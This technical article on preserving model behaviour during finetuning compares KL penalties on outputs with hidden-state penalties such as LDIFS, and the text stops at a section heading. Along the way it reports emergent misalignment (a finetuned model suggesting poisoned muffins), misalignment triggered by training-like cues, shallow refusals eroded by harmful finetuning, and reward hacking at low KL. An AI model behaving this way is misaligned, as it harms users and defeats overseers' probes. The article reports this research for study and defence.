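# Preserving a model's behaviour during finetuning: penalties on outputs compared with penalties on hidden states

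## Why finetuning changes more than intended, and where a penalty can act

Finetuning is the further training of a trained language model on a smaller, more specialised set of examples, such as legal questions or code in an unusual programming language. Developers use it because training a model from scratch costs far more. Finetuning generally teaches the new task well enough, but the weights that produce the new skill also produce everything else the model does, so changing them usually has unintended effects. A common remedy is to add a penalty to the training objective that grows as the model diverges from the original. There is less agreement about where to measure that divergence. A developer can compare the original and finetuned models' next-word probabilities or the internal activations that produce them, and penalties on each constrain different things.

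### From a token to a probability

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, looks up each token in a table and retrieves a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector for the last token, "is", then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention block brings in information from earlier tokens (here, that the sentence concerns France and a capital), and a feed-forward block then processes the vector by itself. Neither block replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it:

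new vector = old vector + update

This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. A model with 40 layers and hidden states of 5,000 numbers each computes 200,000 of these numbers for every token.

After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a final matrix that has one row for each vocabulary entry. Out come the logits, one score z per token. The softmax function turns these into probabilities:

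pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

"Paris" might receive a probability of 0.9, with the remaining 0.1 spread across the rest of the vocabulary. The software draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Finetuning, in its usual supervised form, trains the model on example answers by adjusting the weights, the learned entries of all these matrices, to make each correct next token more probable. The task loss is the average of −log p over those tokens, so it does not measure what the model does on inputs outside the training set.

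Full finetuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each chosen matrix W and learns a correction to it, the product BA of two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a correction of rank 32 has about 262,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in W itself. The thin matrices make up an adapter, and switching it off restores the model as it was before finetuning. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) use this to compute a penalty with little extra memory, by running each input a second time with the adapter disabled. The reference model is the frozen earlier copy, and the prior behaviour is what that copy does on inputs that the developer did not mean to affect.

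### Lost skills and unwanted traits

People have long complained that finetuning makes models forget. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a transformer of 2 million parameters, trained on addition, then reversing digits, then sorting them, then modular addition. Without any countermeasure, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one.

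In models of practical size, the damage is milder and less uniform. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a run that taught Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to write programs in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. The run used a variant of LoRA and trained 0.5% of the parameters. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 76.5% to 73.9%. The school mathematics score fell by 1.5 points, which is only three problems out of 200, and the Python coding score fell by 0.6 points, which is one problem out of 164. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tabulates earlier studies that found an MMLU loss of about 2% in one case and about 10% in another.

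It is doubtful that small adapters prevent forgetting in general, though the FORM paper credits its small adapter with doing so. When Marek and colleagues finetuned a model of 205 million parameters on mathematical text, LoRA learned less than full finetuning and forgot more.

Tests of general knowledge can also miss the damage. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, trained seven models on legal and medical material and measured what each could do under ideal prompting, what it did by default and how reliably it followed instructions. After legal training, a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters scored slightly higher on knowledge and instruction-following (up 0.4% and 0.7%), but its multilingual robustness fell by 16.4%.

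Forgetting depends partly on how much spare capacity a model has. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, close to the limit of what it could store, and found that it could then learn Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with less prior training had spare capacity and did not face the same trade-off. Another explanation, which *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* attributes to Kotha and colleagues, is that finetuning skews how the model implicitly infers which task it faces, while leaving the old ability intact. A penalty cannot add missing capacity, whichever distance it uses, but it could help in the second case because the old ability is still there to protect.

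Emergent misalignment is a different kind of spillover, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples produces broad harmful behaviour that none of the examples contain. Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered it by accident and reported it in February 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they finetuned several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with a reply that contained a security flaw and gave no hint of it. They then asked the models questions unrelated to programming. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, a finetuned model suggested muffins laced with antifreeze. The finetuned GPT-4o gave clearly misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while GPT-4o without the finetuning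 almost never did.

The news site The Decoder reported that two control models trained by Betley's team showed no misalignment. One was trained on the same requests with secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure replies, but the users in the data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the researchers concluded that the apparent intention behind it mattered. The number of examples also mattered, since training on 500 had little effect.

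The lower of the two rates is the fairer headline figure. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team picked the eight questions behind the 20% figure after seeing the answers, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of twelve open models showed it in both training runs, and those two each had more than 200 billion parameters. Their criterion was strict, since they counted only how much more misaligned a model was after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found more misalignment after training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance than after training on insecure code.

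Schreiber and Goldstein also found that, in the runs that became misaligned, the models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment was detectable. Learning the task therefore largely didn't require the misalignment, so a penalty might be able to prevent the misalignment while still letting the model learn the task.

### The general objective

Nearly all the penalties at issue fit one formula:

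total loss = task loss + λ × distance from the reference model

The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the formula describes ordinary finetuning, and as λ grows very large, the model stays as it began, at least in whatever the distance measures. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model to raise a reward, the developer instead maximises the reward minus β times the distance. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert treats this penalty as the standard way to control drift from the reference model, though he notes that some 2026 recipes, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have dropped it.

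Researchers disagree about how much the penalty limits new learning. Thede and colleagues found that general-purpose regularisation reduced forgetting only by also reducing the gains from training. Marek and colleagues argue that this trade-off is avoidable if the model has spare capacity and the objective includes data representing the old behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues raise a problem that spare capacity does not solve. A penalty based on a generic distance does not distinguish wanted from unwanted changes, so it may limit learning of the new task as well as the side effect.

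The formula leaves open where to measure the distance. The candidates are the weights, the hidden states and the outputs.

Weight-space penalties are the simplest to compute. L2-SP, for example, adds λ‖θ − θ₀‖², the squared distance between the current weights θ and the starting weights θ₀, and needs no comparison inputs. Mukhoti, Gal and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. CLIP forgot less with L2-SP than with the other established finetuning methods, but more than with a penalty on internal features. One weakness of L2-SP is that a large change to one weight can affect what the model computes far less than a small change to another. Elastic weight consolidation therefore penalises changes more heavily for weights that matter to old tasks, and Shenfeld,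 Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, note that it can serve as an approximation to minimising change in the outputs. In their own experiments, the size of the weight change did not track forgetting consistently. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues which found that a model needs a smaller weight update to become broadly misaligned (emergent misalignment) than to become misaligned only on the narrow task. If that holds generally, a penalty on weight distance favours broad misalignment over narrow.

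A hidden-state penalty compares the activations of the original and finetuned models on the same input. LDIFS, a feature penalty proposed by Mukhoti and colleagues, compares them at several layers, while a subspace penalty penalizes only changes along chosen directions. An output penalty compares the models' next-token probabilities, usually with the KL divergence, an asymmetric measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both kinds of penalty need anchor data, which are the inputs used for the comparison. These may be the finetuning examples or a separate collection, and this choice can matter as much as the choice of distance measure.

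### What "preserving behaviour" can mean

Researchers who set out to preserve a model's behaviour do not always want to preserve the same thing.

The simplest aim is for the finetuned model to give the same answers as the original model on old inputs. Marek and colleagues adopt this aim when they define forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on prior data. Its great advantage is that anyone can check it by running both models on the old inputs and comparing their outputs.

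Often the aim is to preserve a model's dispositions, meaning what it would do on inputs nobody has tried, and identical test results don't show that these are unchanged. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. The rate rose to 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, which made the questions resemble the training data. GPT-4.1, finetuned on the teaching-purposes control data from the original study, also gave misaligned answers when the questions carried cues from the training prompts. Both models would have passed an evaluation without those cues.

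Another aim is to preserve the model's internal structure, so that tools built on the reference model keep working. The most common such tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in a hidden state. A developer might use one to monitor a deployed model for signs of deception, and would want it to stay accurate after the next round of finetuning.

This last aim can mean preserving information somewhere in the model's representations, or preserving it where an existing tool can read it. Mukhoti and colleagues explain that after finetuning, an old classifier may no longer separate CLIP's image representations into the right categories, while a newly trained probe still does. They measure forgetting by the accuracy of new probes, so for their purpose the model has kept its knowledge. For the developer with a monitor already in place, the same result would be a failure.

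The best place for a penalty may therefore depend on the aim. Someone who needs a customer-service model to keep giving the same answers has reason to penalise changes in those answers. Someone who needs an old probe to keep working cares about the hidden states it reads, and perhaps about only one direction in them. Dispositions on untested inputs are harder to preserve because no one can measure them directly during training, and there are two conflicting initial intuitions about where to put the penalty.

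One argument for penalising changes in outputs is that users see only the outputs. If two models gave the same probabilities on every possible input, no user could tell them apart or be harmed by their internal differences. An output penalty also leaves the model free to reorganise itself internally, which it may need to do to learn. There is some evidence that output drift on one set of inputs helps predict changes in behaviour on others. In language-model experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence on the new task alone accounted for much of the variation in forgetting on unrelated benchmarks (R² = 0.71). But a penalty can compare outputs only on its anchor data, not on every possible input.

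The intuition behind penalising changes to hidden states is that they help produce behaviour on every input, including untested ones, so keeping them stable might protect behaviour that no test covers. Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that hidden states are worth attention. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after harmful finetuning and isolated a direction that they call a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned versions suppressed the behaviour. In some cases, changes along this direction were detectable before misalignment appeared in sampled answers. However, a hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and a shift along one direction may add little to the total distance, so a penalty on the whole hidden state might not prevent that shift even if the direction controls the behaviour.

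## Penalising change in the output distribution

Most output penalties use the KL divergence, which for two distributions p and q is

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when p and q agree on every token and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Because the measure is asymmetric, a developer has to decide which model comes first.

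### What each direction punishes

The reference model's probabilities are π₀ and the finetuned model's are π. KL(π₀‖π) weights each token by its probability under the reference model, so it grows when the finetuned model stops producing tokens that the reference model often produced. KL(π‖π₀) weights each token by its probability under the finetuned model, so it grows when the finetuned model starts producing tokens that the reference model almost never produced.

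Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and the reference model starts its reply with "Sorry" (probability 0.9), "I" (0.099) or "Sure" (0.001). If finetuning cuts "I" to 0.0001 and adds the difference to "Sorry", KL(π₀‖π) is 0.59 nats and KL(π‖π₀) is 0.10. If finetuning instead raises "Sure" to 0.1, taking the probability from "Sorry", KL(π₀‖π) is 0.10 and KL(π‖π₀) is 0.37. KL(π‖π₀) therefore gives the stronger signal to a developer who fears new bad behaviour, and KL(π₀‖π) to one who fears losing old behaviour.

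Researchers call the two directions of KL divergence "forward" and "reverse", but they do not all measure from the same distribution, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" to mean KL(π₀‖π), while *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean the divergence from an ideal model of the new task to the model in training.

### Computing the penalty and its gradient

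In supervised finetuning, the software runs each batch of text through the finetuned model and then through the reference model, storing gradients only for the finetuned one. Both models read the same preceding tokens, so the software can compare their full output distributions at every position of the answer. It computes the KL divergence at each position and averages the results.

Full finetuning needs a second copy of the weights to calculate the original model's output distribution, while LoRA needs only one copy, with the adapter switched off. The distributions also take up memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, each model produces 150 million probabilities for a 1,000-token answer. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, cut the number of examples each processor handled at once from four to one to free memory for the calculation.

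Reinforcement learning often uses an estimate that takes less computation because it uses only the token y that the model sampled. The quantity log π(y) − log π₀(y) averages to KL(π‖π₀), but single values are noisy and can be negative. A less noisy estimate sets ρ = π₀(y)/π(y) and computes (ρ − 1) − log ρ. When y is sampled from π, ρ averages 1, so the added term ρ − 1 averages 0, and the total is never negative.

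The penalty acts on the model through its gradient. In KL(π₀‖π), only the part −Σᵢ π₀ᵢ log πᵢ depends on the finetuned model, and the softmax gives log πᵢ = zᵢ − log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Differentiating with respect to the logit of token k yields

∂KL(π₀‖π)/∂zₖ = πₖ − π₀ₖ

Training moves the logits against the gradient, so the penalty lowers a token's logit if the finetuned model gives that token more probability than the reference model does, and raises the logit if it gives less. At the first training step the two models are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero. The penalty takes effect only after the task loss has changed the model.

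The task loss has a gradient of the same form, πₖ − yₖ, where y is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. Adding λ times the penalty's gradient and setting the total to zero gives π = (y + λπ₀)/(1 + λ). At a single position, training therefore moves the model towards a weighted average of the training answer and the reference model's prediction. If the reference model gave the correct token almost no probability, this average gives it about 0.91 at λ = 0.1 but only 0.5 at λ = 1, which is one way a strong penalty can block a new task.

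The gradient of KL(π‖π₀) with respect to logit k is πₖ[log(πₖ/π₀ₖ) − KL(π‖π₀)]. The factor πₖ makes this tiny for any token to which the finetuned model assigns almost no probability, so the penalty does little to restore that token's probability. The gradient of KL(π₀‖π) stays close to −π₀ₖ for such a token, so that penalty still pushes its probability back up.

Backpropagation carries the error from the logits through the final matrix and then back through each layer. Every trainable weight that affects the logits receives a gradient, but no hidden state has a target value, so the model's internals can change in any way that doesn't change the logits.

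In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Andrew Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 to be less toxic with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and has a KL penalty built into its formula. They found small changes spread over many layers and conjectured that the KL term was responsible. The penalty's gradient does reach every layer, but this only weakly supports the conjecture, because the gradient of the task loss does too. The penalty is also the same whether one layer or all of them produced a given change in the logits.

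### The optimum in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning the model writes an answer x, a reward function gives it a score r(x), and training maximises

J = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀)

Here π(x) and π₀(x) are the probabilities of whole answers, and E is the average over answers that the finetuned model writes. The KL between whole answers equals the sum of the per-token KLs along those answers. Writing out the definition and collecting terms gives

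J = −β Σₓ π(x) log [π(x) / (π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β))]

Let Z be the sum of π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) over all possible answers, and define π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)/Z, which is a proper probability distribution. The objective becomes

J = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on the finetuned model and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π equals π*. This optimal model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1.

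In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. In this interpretation, the penalty is part of the goal. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Several research groups had already seen a milder form of this collapse, in which text became repetitive and less fluent.

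Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The common answer earns a reward of 0 and the rare one a reward of 1. At β = 0.5, the rare answer's weight is 0.1 × e² ≈ 0.74 and the common answer's is 0.9, so the rare answer's probability rises to about 0.45. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability exceeds 0.999. If the rare answer had started at one in a million, it would reach only about 2% at the same β. On the training prompts, answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions to one another.

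Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not explain why average reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL in experiments by Bai and colleagues, and that it gives little help in choosing β. They also note that a real network may be unable to represent π*.

### Measured effects in supervised finetuning

Supervised finetuning has no such simple optimum across a whole model, so the penalty's effect there has to be determined by experiment. Elcock and colleagues finetuned all the weights of four open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on either mathematics or programming problems. They measured 15 kinds of behaviour outside those tasks, including refusal of harmful requests, hallucination, sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the evidence) and stated willingness to accept correction or shutdown.

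For two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, they added KL(π‖π₀) at three strengths and compared 112 scores with those of the original models. A score counted as equivalent to the original if a statistical test ruled out a change of more than 5 percentage points. The remaining scores had either clearly shifted or were too uncertain to classify.

| Penalty strength β | Average size of change | Shifted | Equivalent |
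|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary finetuning) | 4.68 points | 32 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 points | 33 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 points | 27 | 35 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 points | 13 | 46 |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, and the weakest reduced it very little. Each configuration was run only once, so the small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise. Across all four models, ordinary finetuning improved about as many scores as it worsened, and a stronger penalty tended to undo both the improvements and the declines. A model that learned nothing would also show no drift, so these figures don't show how much the penalty reduced learning of new skills.

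The researchers also examined the models' hidden states. For seven concepts, such as refusal and power-seeking, they gathered pairs of contrasting examples and measured the distance between the average hidden states of the two sides in one layer. Ordinary finetuning reduced this distance for several concepts. Changes in the distance correlated with changes in the matching behaviour, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.95 in absolute value. The output penalty partly restored the distance, although it doesn't use hidden states. On Qwen2.5-3B after mathematics training, the distance for refusal was 87% of its original size at β = 0.05 and 92% at higher strengths. This is some evidence that constraining outputs also constrains hidden states, but it covers only one distance in one layer.

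Reinforcement learning on the same tasks appears to have done less damage than any of the supervised runs. Its average change across the four models was 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for ordinary finetuning. The reinforcement learning runs also had a KL penalty, with a coefficient of only 0.005. This coefficient is not strictly comparable with the supervised one, because it weights the penalty against a reward rather than a loss, but such a weak penalty is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

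### Output drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning stays close to the original model even without a penalty, because it trains on answers the model has just written. It therefore mostly raises the probability of correct answers that the model was already fairly likely to give. Supervised finetuning pulls the model towards answers from elsewhere, which may be very far from anything it would have written. They call reinforcement learning's tendency to find nearby solutions "RL's Razor", and argue that the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, predicts how much a model forgets.

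The researchers tested the idea most thoroughly on a toy task with handwritten digits. A small network learned to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any label of the right parity counted as correct, so an even digit could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. Many solutions were therefore equally accurate but at different distances from the starting network. They measured forgetting on a separate task, recognising clothes. KL(π₀‖π) on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and KL(π‖π₀) explained 93%. The distance between hidden activations explained only 52% to 55%. The relationship was weaker for language models (R² = 0.71). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the toy task.

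Drift and forgetting could be correlated because a third factor causes both. To check, the researchers calculated the labels that would make the digit network perfectly accurate with the least possible KL, and trained a network on them with ordinary supervised learning. This network forgot even less than the networks trained by reinforcement learning. On this task at least, the target answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

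Their theory also supports this. With rewards of 0 or 1, and under idealised conditions that real networks may not meet, they prove that reinforcement learning without a penalty converges to the fully correct solution with the smallest KL(π‖π₀). If every correct answer is available to the model, that solution is the reference model restricted to correct answers, and π* also approaches it as β shrinks to zero. However, their best predictor of forgetting is the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π).

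Two other groups have since found exceptions. Chen and colleagues compared supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning on instruction-following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. After training on general knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost 38.5 points on other tasks with supervised finetuning and nothing with reinforcement learning. But across two smaller models, they found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting. One Llama model had forgotten nothing after arithmetic training, with a KL of 70.6, but had lost 26.2 points after instruction training, with a KL of 61.1. Within each task, reinforcement learning always gave the smallest KL and the least forgetting, so KL separated the two methods well, but the same KL corresponded to different amounts of forgetting on different tasks.

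*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) reports the other exception. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on science questions, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised finetuning did, despite a larger KL from the original model. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads that the original model had relied on for the task, while supervised finetuning kept 52%. This is a weak test of RL's Razor because it covers only one model and measures KL on the old tasks instead of the new one. It also starts the reinforcement learning from the supervised model, so the two methods are not independent alternatives.

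Chen and colleagues also tested the penalty by running GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with none. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Learning and forgetting were similar with and without the penalty, except for Llama models trained on instruction-following. The source of the training answers mattered more than the penalty for these tasks. In supervised finetuning, models forgot much less when they generated fresh training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

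A simple mathematical model in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) helps explain why outside answers do harm. It treats a model's output as a mixture of an old component and a new one. If training uses only new data, the supervised loss falls steadily as the weight on the old component shrinks, and is lowest when that weight is zero. An output penalty counteracts this by raising the loss as the old component shrinks, at least on the anchor data.

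### Small averages and extreme rewards

A low KL is reassuring only if important changes make it rise, and there are two well-studied cases in which they may not.

Averaging the KL penalty over tokens can make a large change at one position add very little to the loss. In the earlier example, raising the probability of "Sure" from 0.001 to 0.1 makes the model a hundred times more likely to begin complying with a dangerous request, and adds 0.37 nats to KL(π‖π₀) at that position. If the other tokens of a 400-token answer do not change, the average KL per token is below 0.001 nats. At a penalty strength of 0.1, this adds less than 0.0001 to the loss.

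Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found this vulnerability in chat models. Safety training had changed the models' probabilities mainly in the first few tokens of a reply, and finetuning on harmful examples changed those same tokens most. The researchers' loss gives each position t its own constraint strength βₜ. The gradient that raises a training token's probability begins at full weight and shrinks as the finetuned model makes that token more probable than the reference model did. It shrinks faster where βₜ is larger, and they set larger values for the first five tokens than for the rest. Harmful finetuning then damaged refusals much less, and the models could still learn ordinary tasks. The method depends on knowing where the decisive tokens are. For refusals they come at the start, but a security flaw in generated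 code could depend on a token anywhere in the answer.

The other case arises in reinforcement learning when the reward is wrong. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the measured reward as true usefulness plus an error. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed because extreme errors are rare but not exponentially rare, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL while being no more useful than the reference model.

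To illustrate their construction, suppose the chance of a reward above t falls as 1/t³. A model that raises the chance of rewards above one million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵ gains at least 10 points of average reward. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability times the log of the factor by which it rose, or 10⁻⁵ × log(10¹³), which is about 0.0003 nats. If the chance fell exponentially instead, as e⁻ᵗ, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10 nats, because the log of that factor would be about a million.

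How much this matters in practice is uncertain. Kwa and colleagues sampled rewards from two open reward models and mostly found light tails. They also searched for text that one of these models would wrongly score highly. A version of Llama 2 that produced the highest-scoring such text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of more than 13 nats from the original model, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. The researchers note that the harmful low-KL solutions are only some of the high-scoring ones, and training might not find them. The problem cannot occur if the reward is bounded.

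Even light-tailed errors may not lead to good outcomes, however. The proof that they do assumes that errors are independent of usefulness, which the researchers doubt. They suggest that dependence between the two may explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall as models optimised harder against small reward models.

### The penalty in recent reinforcement learning

Much recent reinforcement learning uses verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Those rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so the heavy-tailed failure cannot occur. A faulty checker can still reinforce wrong answers, because a wrong answer that passes the check gets the same reward as a correct one.

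A KL penalty is less needed when the reward is bounded and mostly accurate, because its main purpose was to limit the damage from reward errors. Practice in 2025 and 2026 has been mixed. Elcock and colleagues kept the penalty with a coefficient of 0.005, and Chen and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. Shenfeld and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, as did Rojas Nunez and colleagues. The latter describe GRPO as an algorithm without an explicit KL penalty, but the version that Elcock and colleagues write out includes one, so setting its coefficient to zero is a choice. Lambert's examples of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 show that some large developers have also chosen to omit the penalty.

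## Penalising change in the hidden states

For a hidden-state penalty, the software again runs each text through both models, but it compares their hidden states, at matching layers and tokens, instead of their output probabilities:

penalty = λ × Σ ‖h − h₀‖²

Here h is the finetuned model's hidden state and h₀ is the reference model's. The term ‖h − h₀‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates, and Σ sums this over the chosen layers and tokens. The gradient with respect to h is 2λ(h − h₀), so the penalty pulls each hidden state straight back towards its value in the reference model, harder the further it has moved. As with the KL divergence, the pull is zero at the first training step.

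### Layers, tokens and distance

A penalty on one layer's hidden state sends gradients only to the weights used to compute it. In a model with 24 layers, a penalty at layer 10 does not constrain the top 14 layers. Because the residual stream is a running sum, a shift that begins in layer 5 usually persists into later layers, and a penalty on every layer counts it again at each layer where it persists.

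Experiments have not settled which layers to match. Mukhoti and colleagues found that matching only the last layer of CLIP's image encoder protected old knowledge much less than matching several layers. Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, tried layers 5, 10 and 20 of the 24-layer text model BERT-large. Layer 5 worked best with small training sets and layer 20 with large ones.

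The developer also has to choose which tokens the penalty covers. In a language model, the hidden states of later tokens depend on those of earlier ones through attention, but a penalty on the final token alone allows the model to process the rest of the text differently.

The distance can be squared or angular. A cosine penalty, 1 − cos(h, h₀), depends only on the angle between the two vectors. Ignoring their lengths is harmless after the last layer, because the model rescales the vector there anyway. In earlier layers length matters, because a longer vector makes every later update relatively smaller. If both vectors are first scaled to length 1, their squared distance is 2 − 2cos(h, h₀), which is twice the cosine penalty. LDIFS scales its features this way at each layer, so it penalises changes of angle even though it is named after a squared distance.

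### Sums, means and penalty strength

Some implementations add up the squared differences over the coordinates of a hidden state, and others average them. Qwen2.5-7B has hidden states of 3,584 numbers. Suppose finetuning moves one of them by 3 units along a single direction. With λ = 1, the two versions give:

| | Penalty | Pull back along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over coordinates | 3² = 9 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
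| Mean over coordinates | 9 / 3,584 ≈ 0.0025 | 6 / 3,584 ≈ 0.0017 |

The same calculation holds for any direction and any distance. Averaging divides the pull by 3,584, so a developer who switches from a sum to a mean must multiply λ by 3,584 to keep the same penalty. Averaging over the model's 28 layers as well raises the factor to about 100,000. Averaging over tokens matters less, because the task loss is usually an average over tokens too.

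Values of λ from different papers are therefore not comparable unless the papers also use the same averaging, scaling and model width. Mukhoti and colleagues use λ = 10, but on features of length 1, so the squared distance is at most 4 per layer. Nam, Kim and Jeong (2025), in *Learning from the Undesirable*, use λ = 5 on unscaled hidden states. Their formula sums over coordinates, but in a caption they call the same loss a mean squared error, which would normally be an average over coordinates. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, the sum is 4,096 times the average.

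Very large activations cause a different problem. In many transformers, a few coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, often at the first token. Suppose one coordinate is 1,000, the other 3,583 are about 1, and finetuning changes every coordinate by 1%. The large coordinate adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance, while the others together add about 0.36. More than 99% of the penalty then comes from the large coordinate, so a λ that keeps the total penalty reasonable barely restrains changes in the others.

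Cosine distance has the same weakness. If finetuning reversed the sign of all 3,583 ordinary coordinates and left the large one alone, the cosine similarity would still be 0.993. A developer can avoid this problem by dividing each coordinate by its typical variation in the reference model, or by leaving the affected tokens out of the penalty.

### LDIFS and the move from weights to features

Mukhoti and colleagues arrived at their feature penalty by asking why the weight penalty L2-SP had caused less forgetting in CLIP than the other established methods, though models trained with it often learned the new task less well. They found that under L2-SP the models' internal features moved away from those of the original model early in training and then partly returned, while under the other methods they kept moving away.

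This suggested that L2-SP works by keeping the features stable indirectly, by penalising weight distance. The researchers therefore penalised feature distance directly. Their method, LDIFS, compares the features of the original and finetuned encoders at five points. The version of CLIP in their main experiments represents an image as 50 tokens of 768 numbers at each point, so the comparison covers 192,000 numbers per image.

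They tested it on ten image classification tasks, including car models, textures and satellite photographs. After each run, they trained new linear probes on the other datasets and recorded how much the probes' accuracy had changed. The table shows the average of the ten results for each of three methods, all of which began with the same kind of pretrained classifier on top of CLIP.

| Method | Accuracy on the new task | Change on other tasks |
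|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 91.6% | −2.6 points |
| L2-SP | 90.7% | +0.3 points |
| LDIFS | 91.7% | +0.9 points |

Both penalties prevented forgetting on average, and LDIFS did so without lowering accuracy on the new task. Its advantage was clearest after the tasks that caused the most forgetting. After training on photographs of house numbers, the model lost 8.7 points on other tasks with ordinary finetuning, 2.1 with L2-SP and 0.3 with LDIFS. L2-SP did slightly better than LDIFS after two of the ten tasks.

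The researchers computed the penalty only on the finetuning images, yet the features also stayed close to the original ones on other image collections. They chose λ by accuracy on the new task. Among values from 0.01 to 100, 10 gave the best accuracy, so a fairly strong penalty did not hinder learning.

They then trained CLIP on three sequences of three tasks. Each sequence began with house numbers and ended with aerial scenes. The middle task was everyday objects in two of the sequences, in a different version each time, and cars in the other. In the first sequence, accuracy on house numbers fell from its peak by 6.5 points with ordinary finetuning, 4.5 with L2-SP and 0.4 with LDIFS. In the other two sequences, it fell by 0.7 and 0.2 points with LDIFS.

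The same experiment also tested older methods that penalise changes elsewhere in the network. Learning without Forgetting, which matches the original model's logits, lost 3.8 points on house numbers, and a method that matches only last-layer features lost 3.2. On six datasets outside the sequence, these methods lost 4.2 and 3.8 points respectively, while LDIFS gained 0.1. This supports matching hidden states at several depths, but the scores come from new probes trained on the features, which suits a method that protects features. The gap might have been smaller on a test of whether the model still gave its old answers.

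Mukhoti and colleagues found similar results with other vision models but left language models to future work. Kaczér and colleagues have since studied them.

### Distance and lost information

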